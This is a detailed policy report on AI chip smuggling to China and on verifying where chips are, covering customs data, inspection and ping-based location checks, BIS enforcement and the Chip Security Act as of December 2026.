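Customs data provide a check that does not depend on dealers or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

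At the prices and mix of chip models that Epoch assumes for the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling. Some of these chips could be the same ones as in the Super Micro case.

For smuggled chips, the importing country has the higher figure, the reverse of the gap in Indonesia's CFC records. CFC smugglers had to get past customs at the destination. Chip smugglers have more to hide from customs in the exporting country, because the sale is legal in China and the buyer there has little reason to disguise the goods. If the servers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport had reached China, for example, Malaysia would have recorded a shipment of components, or no export at all, while Chinese customs might well have recorded servers.

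A gap between import and export figures could also have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values usually do not, but these add only a small percentage to the price of something as expensive as an AI server. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but this has little effect on two-year totals.

Customs codes could explain more of the gap. Tom's Hardware notes that heading 8471 covers everything from laptops to AI servers, and Taiwan's trade data show only the total for the heading. A Malaysian exporter might honestly declare a partly built server as computer parts, while the Chinese importer declares it as a server. This would explain the whole gap only if exporters declared billions of dollars of goods this way.

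The most plausible innocent explanation is that the servers took an indirect route. Customs offices generally record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. According to TrendForce (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro began shipping from its new capacity there, up to 5,000 racks a month, at the end of 2024. If a dealer in Hong Kong buys a server made in Johor and sells it to a company in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. This is innocent if the server contains no controlled chips.

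An analyst could test this explanation by checking Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and other trading hubs. If they came to much less than $3.2 billion, it could not account for the gap. The recording rule could also hide smuggling. A server assembled in California and smuggled through Kuala Lumpur should appear in China's statistics as American, so it would not show up in the Malaysian comparison.

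Records of individual shipments do not settle the matter either. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. That value is less than half a per cent of the gap. C4ADS counted only chips named in the available documents, and smugglers have a strong reason to omit the names.

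### What BIS can follow up abroad

BIS has little money for investigating such leads. CNAS put its enforcement budget at about $55 million a year, and estimated that the smugglers in three cases journalists reported had probably made about $140 million in profit. The whole agency's 2025 budget was $191 million, which also had to cover the controls on Russia. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even $450 million would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its workload, and they describe its technology as outdated.

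The Super Micro case also shows how long an investigation can take. Epoch notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before prosecutors made their allegations public. The December 2025 inspection came about seven months after the weeks when, according to prosecutors, $510 million of servers went to China, so it would have been too late to stop those shipments even if the inspector had recognized the replicas.

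Epoch's median estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips, enough to fill about 58,000 eight-chip servers. Officials would also have to look for these servers among a much larger number of lawful ones, so Avellar and Grunewald favour checks that exporters and outside auditors can carry out alongside BIS.

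## Methods for checking where a chip is

Officials, exporters or auditors can check where a chip is by following its paperwork, visiting the data centre, inspecting it by video, asking the owner to send it in, or timing its response to a signal. In each case, they compare what they find with a record of where the chip should be.

### The chip registry

An inspector who counts 900 H100s in a data centre in Johor cannot tell whether any are missing unless she knows how many should be there. A chip registry, a central list of chips, would supply that number. According to IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the registry might hold each chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the country or site where it should be running.

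Mobile networks already use a similar method. Every handset has its own identification number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones. A chip registry would have to list every chip, not only those reported missing, because smugglers would not report their own.

The registry is most useful for detecting missing chips. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen will probably not respond to signals from an American server, and its owner will not offer it for inspection. Officials would notice its absence only if they had a list of the chips that should respond. The closest equivalent to a registry covers only data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users". These must keep inventory logs and report to the agency twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the logs to other buyers.

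Someone would also have to update the registry at every resale. CNAS (2025) proposed notices of re-exports and ownership transfers, which would supply the updates if resellers sent them. Avellar and Grunewald warn that covering re-exports depends on foreign companies and governments, some of which may not cooperate. If the registry fell out of date, inspectors would waste time looking for chips that an owner had lawfully sold.

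Some checks need much less detailed records. If export filings suggest that a company bought 10,000 chips but its only known site has room for a few hundred, an inspector has good reason to investigate, even without knowing any serial numbers.

### Tracing documents

An auditor picks chips at random and follows each one through the records, from the manufacturer to the exporter, the buyer and the data centre. She first checks that the names, quantities and destinations on the licence match those on the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement about how it will use the chips. Then she compares the licence with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the log of the warehouse that received the goods. If the waybill lists 50 servers and the warehouse recorded 48, she asks about the other two.

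Matching documents don't prove where the chips are, because a smuggler who controls the buyer can write documents that match. Chips can also leave a warehouse the day after they are logged there. Avellar and Grunewald think the method would work mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. They see its most practical use as checking that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers, since the records of later sales belong to foreign resellers.

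Document tracing is cheap and does not disturb the data centre. BIS already has the legal authority to do it, and software could do much of the reading. It is unclear how systematically the agency traces documents now.

### Visiting the data centre

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the inspector its licence, its list of serial numbers and a plan showing which racks hold which machines. At the site, the inspector compares the serial numbers on the equipment with the list, takes photographs stamped with the time and place, and writes a report that can guide later visits or licence decisions. Inspectors can come unannounced.

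The inspector doesn't have to read every label. If she picks serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

Here n is the number of chips she picks. If 10 per cent of the chips are gone, each pick has a 90 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that all 30 picks do so is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4 per cent, so she finds the shortfall about 96 per cent of the time. Smaller shortfalls need larger samples:

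| Share of chips missing | 30 chips checked | 100 chips checked | 300 chips checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5 per cent | 79% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10 per cent | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A random sample of 30 chips detects a given percentage of missing chips about as well in a data centre with 100,000 chips as in one with 1,000. But 1 per cent of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, enough for 125 eight-chip servers, and a sample of 30 would usually fail to detect that they were missing.

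Random checks of serial numbers would easily find the largest suspected diversions. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 chips, of which 50,000 were unaccounted for. If those chips really were gone, an auditor with a complete list of serial numbers and Megaspeed's cooperation would have had about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip by checking five at random.

The calculation also depends on the inspector recognizing a missing chip. If convincing dummies replace the missing chips and she spots only half of them, her chance of finding a 10 per cent shortfall with 30 picks drops from 96 to 79 per cent. One defendant in the Super Micro case, which involved alleged dummy servers, is also accused of posing as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the identity of the company's representatives against details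 sent in advance. An inspector can confirm that a chip is genuine by switching it on and having it prove its identity with its built-in secret key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

A successful inspection gives good evidence of what is in the building that day. The chips could leave a week later, so inspectors have to return, and the cost rises with the number of sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 paper on how states might check a future AI treaty, points out that inspections could start immediately but require physical access to data centres. In a foreign country, access depends on the owner and often on the government. Inspections also work for chips without an internet connection. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, presents periodic audits as the option for "air-gapped" data centres,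 which their owners keep off outside networks for security.

### Video inspection

A remote inspector can use fixed cameras, which watch the chips all the time, or direct a staff member to walk through the building with a camera. Arms control inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, keeps its cameras in containers designed to show whether anyone has tampered with them. United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands.

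An AI system could now generate a false picture of a full server room, so Avellar and Grunewald propose several protections. Each camera would hold a digital certificate proving which device the pictures come from, and would be in view of another camera so that nobody could tamper with it unseen. During a walkthrough, the auditor would make requests that the staff could not prepare for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. They also mention a system from nuclear inspections that combines cameras with laser scanners, so that a cheat would have to fool both kinds of sensor at once.

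If these protections hold, video is nearly as good evidence as a visit, although the auditor cannot handle a machine to check that it is real. Video also costs less and can run continuously once the cameras are installed.

Cameras and visits can miss chips that were never declared. The IAEA discovered the same limitation in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s partly because its early inspections concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. A camera in Johor can confirm that 500 declared chips are still there, but it would not show that the same owner bought another 300 through a different company.

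### Asking for a chip back

BIS could ask owners to send in their chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors to them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which the agency draws serial numbers at random from a registry and gives each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. BIS would investigate if the chip arrived late or not at all.

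The sampling arithmetic is the same as for a visit, but one sample can cover a whole country. BIS could ask for 30 chips from 30 companies in Malaysia without anyone leaving Kuala Lumpur.

Owners would object to taking machines apart, but data centres already do this to replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. BIS could also lend owners replacements from a reserve stock, though 30 H100s would cost about $850,000 at the average price that Epoch AI assumes.

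A returned chip proves that the owner could get hold of it within the two-day deadline. That is long enough for air freight within Asia, so the scheme would also require an established courier, whose records show where the parcel began. Embassy staff would have to know how to recognize a replica or a swapped serial number, and would need secure storage. The proposal is to start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

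### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

A GPS receiver, like the one in a phone, works out its position from satellite signals. It can be accurate to about three metres, far better than any other remote method. But data centres are full of metal and electrical interference, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the signals are too weak to get through their walls. Chipmakers would also have to find space for an antenna on the chip.

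GPS also cannot prove a chip's location to somebody who doubts the owner's honesty. The chip calculates its position from unauthenticated signals, and the owner controls the room it sits in. Researchers have built equipment that fakes GPS signals for about $200, and others used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. Encrypted military signals are harder to fake, but chip makers cannot use them. IAPS therefore recommends against relying on GPS alone, and has the same objection to locating chips by nearby mobile-phone masts or wireless networks.

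Internet addresses can also indicate where a chip is. Lava matched addresses to countries to identify the 32 B300s it reported on a Chinese network. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), these were among 4,724 Nvidia GPUs found at addresses placed in China. Lava warned that the method "is not definitive", because traffic can pass through one country while the hardware sits in another. An address can therefore start an investigation but not settle a case by itself.

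### Timing a reply

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the proposed checks to Apple's Find My, which shows owners where their phones are. Ping-based location verification, which IAPS calls "delay-based", gives only a maximum distance between a chip and a landmark server, a computer whose position is known.

The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key, which only the holder of that key can do, and sends back the result. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The exchange takes a few thousandths of a second. Proving the chip's identity this way is called attestation. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse a recorded answer.

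No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

Distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The time is halved because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre-optic cable and about 300 in air or a vacuum.

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. If a chip answers in 2 milliseconds, the signal took at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within about 200 kilometres if the signal went by fibre. It is within 300 kilometres by any route that physics allows. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away. A chip there could not answer in under about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum, or in under about 26 by fibre. Other reply times give these limits:

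| Reply time (milliseconds) | Limit by fibre (km) | Limit at light speed in vacuum (km) | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 300 | No |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 | No |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Only if the signal avoided fibre |
| 50 | 5,000 | 7,500 | Yes |

No signal can travel faster than light, so one fast reply proves that a chip is close to the sender and lets officials clear it. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away or that anyone broke the rules, because a busy network or a deliberate delay can slow any signal. A chip that answers in 50 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Singapore behind a busy network.

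The server counts the time the chip spends signing as travel time, which loosens the limit on the chip's distance. If signing takes 3 milliseconds, a chip in the next room could appear to be up to 300 kilometres away by fibre. The delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the limit still holds. The server can do all the timing, so the result does not depend on the chip's clock.

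The reply time narrows a chip's location to a circle on the map, which may cross borders. A circle of 200 kilometres around Singapore includes Johor in Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Batam. A 2-millisecond reply therefore proves that the chip is not in China, but not that it is in the Singapore data centre named on its licence. IAPS treats ruling out a restricted country and confirming a specific site as separate problems, and considers the first much easier because it takes simpler calculations and fewer servers.

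### How accurate the timing is

IAPS tested the idea on recorded internet delays between cities, using a landmark server in Osaka. A signal from a chip in Tokyo would take 4.665 milliseconds to reach the server one way, so the chip could be at most 933 kilometres away by fibre. No part of China is that close to Osaka. From Shanghai the one-way time was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres, so officials could not rule out China and would investigate.

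The result depends on the signal speed assumed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's limit grows from 933 to about 1,400 kilometres, just enough to reach Shanghai. Officials could then no longer rule out that the chip was there, even though it had never left Japan. IAPS expects that lawful chips might fail such a strict test more than half the time. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem, at least for chips in Tokyo.

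The test is much less useful when many lawful chips fail it. Suppose officials ping 10,000 chips, of which 100 are secretly in China. If half of the lawful chips fail to prove they are close to a landmark server, 5,050 chips remain under suspicion, and only 2 per cent are in China. If adding servers cuts the failure rate among lawful chips to 5 per cent, 595 chips remain, and about 17 per cent are in China. BIS has too few investigators to follow up 5,050 leads, but could probably handle 595, since many would be at the same sites.

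Location checks based on message delay fail mainly because of how internet traffic is routed. A message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 kilometres away, might travel 11,050 kilometres through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. Landmark servers can measure the delays among themselves to learn what is normal on each route, but these delays change over time.

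Officials can narrow the area by combining measurements from several servers. A chip that is within 400 kilometres of Singapore and within 400 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur must lie where the two circles overlap. According to IAPS, such methods are usually accurate to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres. The best recent ones have a median error under 10 kilometres where many servers are nearby. That might be enough to tell one city from another, but it would not distinguish neighbouring data centres.

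A chip's location is hardest to verify near a restricted country. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a chip in Gdansk would have to respond to a local server over fibre within about 1 millisecond to prove that it had not crossed the border. Ordinary delays inside a data centre could use up much of that time.

### What can go wrong

The owner of a chip usually controls the network around it and can manipulate the signal timing used to locate it. In an experiment that IAPS cites, researchers added delays that moved a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres, often without detection. Fast private lines can also make a distant chip look closer than it is if the estimate assumes ordinary internet speeds.

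These tricks work better against an estimate of position than against the distance limit. An estimate assumes typical delays, which an owner can change in either direction. The limit assumes only that no signal travels faster than light in fibre, which is also true of a private cable. Only a faster medium, such as a radio or laser link, could beat the limit. Officials could rule that out by using the speed of light in a vacuum instead, but more lawful chips would then fail the check.

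An intruder who took over a landmark server could make it report false times. In one experiment, researchers shifted the estimated position by about 700 kilometres by manipulating a third of the servers. Officials therefore have to choose between placing servers near the places they worry about, which improves accuracy, and keeping them out of reach of the governments they worry about. The method also depends on the chips' keys staying secret. If someone copied a chip's key, a reply would prove where the key was, but the chip might be somewhere else.

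Chips that are switched off or still in their boxes cannot respond to pings, so pings cannot detect smuggling during shipping and warehousing, when most smuggled chips change hands. Physical trackers can cover this period. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities have put tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted.

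Officials can also learn something when a chip listed in the registry never responds to location checks. The chip may be broken, running in an air-gapped data centre, or smuggled to Shenzhen. One unresponsive chip means little, but if 400 chips sold through the same reseller all fail to respond for six months, BIS knows to question that reseller.

The owner of a smuggled chip has little reason to let it respond to location checks unless there is a penalty for not responding. Geofencing would create one by limiting what a chip can do outside a set area. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing among the main approaches, and IAPS compares it to printer cartridges that work only in the region where they were sold. A chip might slow down or stop until it had proved its location. Such a lock would enforce the rules as well as verify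 them, but a network fault could then shut down a lawful data centre, which is a good reason to try location checks without the lock first.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the tracking Congress has proposed ignores how companies build, deploy and move chips. The objection is fair for chips that are offline, in transit or owned by a chain of small resellers. It is weaker for the large commercial data centres that hold most advanced chips, because they have permanent network connections and can answer a ping without changing how they work.

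The method is also less intrusive than the word "tracking" suggests. The chip's owner can prove to an official roughly where the chip is, but according to Transformer, the method does not reveal the exact location or the data the chip is processing.

### Prototypes and costs

Researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and Nvidia has since confirmed that it is developing its own. The H100 already has the security features that attestation needs, so Nvidia could add the rest by updating the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. The update would also cover chips already sold, if their owners installed it.

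The prototype shows that the exchange works on real hardware, but not how the method performs against an owner trying to cheat or across hundreds of thousands of chips behind different companies' firewalls.

The cost estimates have risen. IAPS first estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It expected to need at most several dozen servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these figures extremely tentative. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even at IAPS's highest running cost, $2.5 million a year would run more than 380 servers, so the newer estimate must allow for a much denser network or other costs such as staff and security.

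Even the highest estimate is modest. Running the whole system for a year would cost about as much as the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth. But these estimates leave out the cost of investigating chips that fail the test, which could easily exceed the cost of running it.

### How IAPS and CSET rank the methods

Avellar and Grunewald rate how reliably each method would detect a violation:

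| Method | Effectiveness | Access to the site or its systems |
|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive |
| Ping-based location verification | High | Not invasive |

The ratings are based on the authors' judgement rather than tests. "High" means that even well-funded groups with ties to a state would find a method difficult to evade. That seems generous for pings, since the earlier IAPS report predicted that technologically advanced opponents could manipulate them. It may also be generous for inspections, given what inspectors allegedly faced in the Super Micro case. The authors recommend combining the methods, using pings for continuous checks, video for periodic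 confirmation and visits for high-risk exports or suspicious results.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judges the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds pings and physical inspections the most feasible. It considers pings more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, inventory software, video inspections and "mail-in" inspections, its term for return requests.

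The four criteria help explain the ranking, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. GPS is accurate and easy to repeat, but an official cannot verify the location it reports. Evidence from a visit is easy to verify, but weekly visits to hundreds of sites would be impractical. Pings are much less accurate than either, but a server can repeat them all day at almost no cost.

The two organisations disagree about return requests, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly as visits. No agency runs such a scheme, so there is no practical experience to resolve the disagreement. A trial in Singapore with a few dozen chips would be cheap and would show how often honest owners miss the deadline.

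CSET is also more cautious about pings than IAPS was. It describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial", and says that location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it stresses that "significant shortcomings" limit the checks' value and have received too little attention. CSET's *Export Controls* summarizes a companion cost-benefit study, which found pings more cost-effective than inspections. The advantage grows as companies install more chips, because each new site needs another visit but may not need another server. The study concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections to follow up leads.

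The report recommends letting each company responsible for a chip choose its own method at first, so that the industry can develop and test several. BIS could later require whichever worked best, or leave the choice open.

CSET wants a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, to keep track of where each chip is meant to be and check that it is there, even after several resales. Otherwise each new owner would have to report where its own chips are, and a smuggler would not do so.

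The organisations also differ on who should run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald would have manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD set up the landmark network, with exporters or end users starting the pings when BIS asks. CSET would give the servers to a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has an obvious conflict because it sells the chips and has played down smuggling. But Nvidia also writes the firmware and makes the keys, so an independent operator would still have to rely on it for proof of which chip is answering.

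## US bills, rules and company commitments on chip location

At the start of December 2026, no general US rule required the owner of an exported AI chip to show where the chip was. Congress was close to passing one, the Chip Security Act, and Nvidia had just told some of its overseas customers to install software that reports their chips' location.

### The bill as introduced

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. The Senate bill is S. 1705. The original House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require a working location verification mechanism on every covered chip before anyone could export it, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country. The department could choose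 any technique that was "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law.

A reporting duty had the same deadline. Anyone with an export licence or other authorization for a chip would have had to tell BIS promptly after obtaining "credible information" that the chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. For example, a server maker that learned from a repair request that servers licensed for Johor were running in Jakarta would have had to report the move, even though the United States has no arms embargo on Indonesia. It would also have had to report servers that were still in Johor if the licensed user had sold them to another company.

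The bill also ordered a one-year study of additional mechanisms, which had to cover workload verification (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing) and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The department would then have had to require any mechanism it judged appropriate within two years. A mechanism for illegally acquired chips could, for example, slow them down or stop them from starting. Foster had announced a similar plan, in which a chip would check for a valid licence before running.

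### How the sponsors rewrote it

On 26 March 2026, the week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text to replace the original Chip Security Act. The approved version required location verification and reports of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. They may be describing different votes, since committees often vote more than once on a bill.

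The sponsors had been reworking the technical requirement since the previous summer. A draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), already named methods that would count as a security mechanism. The changes are easiest to see in an amendment that Huizenga offered three months after the committee vote, apparently to the House's annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) differs from the 2025 bill in these ways:

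| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| What a check must show | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods | Any feasible way of verifying location | Inspections, company statements, pings, or others the department accepts |
| Reports of diversion | Required | The department may require them |
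| Further mechanisms | Required if the department finds them appropriate | The department may require them |
| Kill switches | Within the scope of the study | The amendment does not direct the department to require them |

The longer deadline includes more steps. The department would have to send Congress a report on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signed the amendment on 31 December 2026, the report would be due on 29 July 2027, the proposed rule on 27 September and the final rule at the end of the year, leaving 95 days to collect comments and finish the rule. With the same signing date, the 2025 bill would have required the location requirement to be in place by 29 June.

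The June amendment uses the export rules' categories of chips and computers, but covers only products that their makers designed or marketed for data centres. A gaming card is therefore not covered, even if its processor is fast enough to be on the control list. The amendment also excludes ordinary central processors and network switch chips. A foundry such as TSMC would have no duties under it unless it had also designed the chip.

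The amendment does not direct the department to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States. A shell company in Texas could buy servers that aren't required to have the mechanism and export them under false papers. If Nvidia chose to comply through firmware, it would probably install the same firmware everywhere, which would reduce this problem. The amendment also seems not to cover chips already abroad until somebody re-exports or transfers them, which could leave out most of the chips sold before the rule took effect.

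### What would count as a check

The June amendment lists three kinds of mechanism: a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's approved site, ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, and a periodic statement by a company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment's term for this statement is "attestation", which here means a promise by a company rather than a cryptographic proof by a chip. The department could also accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a country of concern.

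A company could rely on such a statement only if the department found it reliable or it was headquartered in the United States. The department would also have to be satisfied that a US-based company kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Frankfurt could probably meet these conditions, but a server maker that had sold its machines to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur could not, because it would no longer control them.

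The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, based on the risk of diversion. It might accept statements for chips in Frankfurt and demand pings and inspections for chips in Kuala Lumpur. This would concentrate effort where smuggling is more likely, but companies would lobby for the easiest method.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) supports the bill by citing a smuggling case that involved dummy servers. The case is a good argument for a check that tests the chip itself, but a weaker one for the June amendment, under which the kind of audit that dummy servers are meant to fool could still satisfy the law.

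The amendment also does not direct the department to require location mechanisms that need physical changes to a chip. This is compatible with pings, which need only software or firmware, and makes it unlikely that the department would order chipmakers to add satellite antennas.

### When a check fails

The two versions differ in when a company would have to report a problem. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter had to report only if it had credible information that something was wrong, so it might have had nothing to report if 400 chips stopped responding for unknown reasons. Under the June amendment, the department could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone illegally to a country of concern, after giving the owner a "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism.

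The June approach is better suited to catching smuggling, because the owner of a smuggled chip can keep it offline. It could also produce many reports about honest owners with broken equipment, and BIS has few people to read them. The department would have to decide how long a chip can stay silent before it must be reported. A one-week limit would produce a very large number of reports, while a six-month limit would give a smuggler plenty of time to sell the chips.

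The June amendment covers fewer kinds of violation. Its "destinations of concern" are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the department adds. The move from Johor to Jakarta would count only if the department listed Indonesia. The export rules also forbid selling chips in Tokyo to the local office of a Shenzhen company without a licence, but the check would not detect such a sale because the chips would still be in Japan.

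### Who would hold the records

Both versions would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to create the chip registry that researchers have proposed, recording the location and current user of every covered chip. Under the 2025 bill, the department could demand information for the registry only from companies with a licence or other authorization. The June amendment extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. A reseller or warehouse operator could then receive a request, although BIS might struggle to enforce one abroad.

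Neither version gives other governments access to the record. If Malaysian customs officers seized a shipment of servers, they would have to ask BIS who owned them, and BIS could refuse to answer. The department would have to explain how companies should share information securely with each other and how the rules would work in countries that restrict data transfers abroad. Congress would receive yearly reports on the mechanisms, partly classified if necessary, but the bill does not require a published count of chips by country.

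The department's reports would have to recommend ways to relax the export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which might benefit exporters and foreign buyers. The 2025 bill says such mechanisms could allow faster and larger shipments to US partners. A Malaysian data centre might accept monitoring more readily if it meant waiting weeks rather than months for a licence, but neither version of the bill guarantees a shorter wait.

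### Kill switches and later changes

A kill switch lets somebody disable a chip remotely. The June amendment provides that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause limits only what the amendment orders the department to do and leaves the department's other powers over exports alone. It is therefore narrower than a ban, though news reports and lobbyists tend to treat such clauses as one. The department would have to find authority for a kill switch in some other law.

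The June amendment also narrows the study of further mechanisms, dropping workload verification and changes to illegally acquired chips from the list of subjects the department must study. It keeps the 2025 bill's useful question about how much it would cost to defeat each method on a large scale. A method would deter nobody if a smuggler could fake the location of 10,000 chips for $50,000, or $5 a chip, but a cost of $5,000 a chip might use up much of the profit.

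The department could waive any of the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Because of this waiver power, a location requirement might not take effect or last even if the act passed.

### Into the defence bill

Few bills pass Congress on their own, so sponsors often attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Huizenga drafted a version in August 2025, apparently for that year's NDAA, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The amendment did not become law.

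The sponsors did better in 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, reported that senators would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. By 11 November, all three were in the Senate version, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had advised on the bills but had not endorsed them.

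On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three bills, among them the Chip Security Act, in the final defence bill. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and that the three bills had changed little. The final defence bill had not yet come out, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was more likely than not to become law.

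Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. The reference to inventories suggests the final wording is closer to the June amendment than to the 2025 bill, which required location verification for every chip.

### The argument over the mandate

Supporters first cite BIS's workload. FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, argues in *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026) that the agency cannot keep up with smugglers without technical help. The agency's small enforcement budget supports this argument. According to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, Foster said when he introduced the bill that the necessary technical tools already existed.

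Other supporters present location checks as a condition of selling chips abroad. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that exporters needed confidence that chips would not reach the Chinese military. American Compass, a conservative think tank, circulated a letter asking Congress to keep all three measures in the final defence bill. The CAIS Action Fund, the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, also backs the Chip Security Act. The supporters are an unusually broad group, including people who worry mainly about China and people who worry mainly about AI itself.

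The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman quotes this in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), an opinion piece against all three bills. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US restrictions. He expects buyers of AI chips to avoid American products too if they come with more conditions than their rivals.

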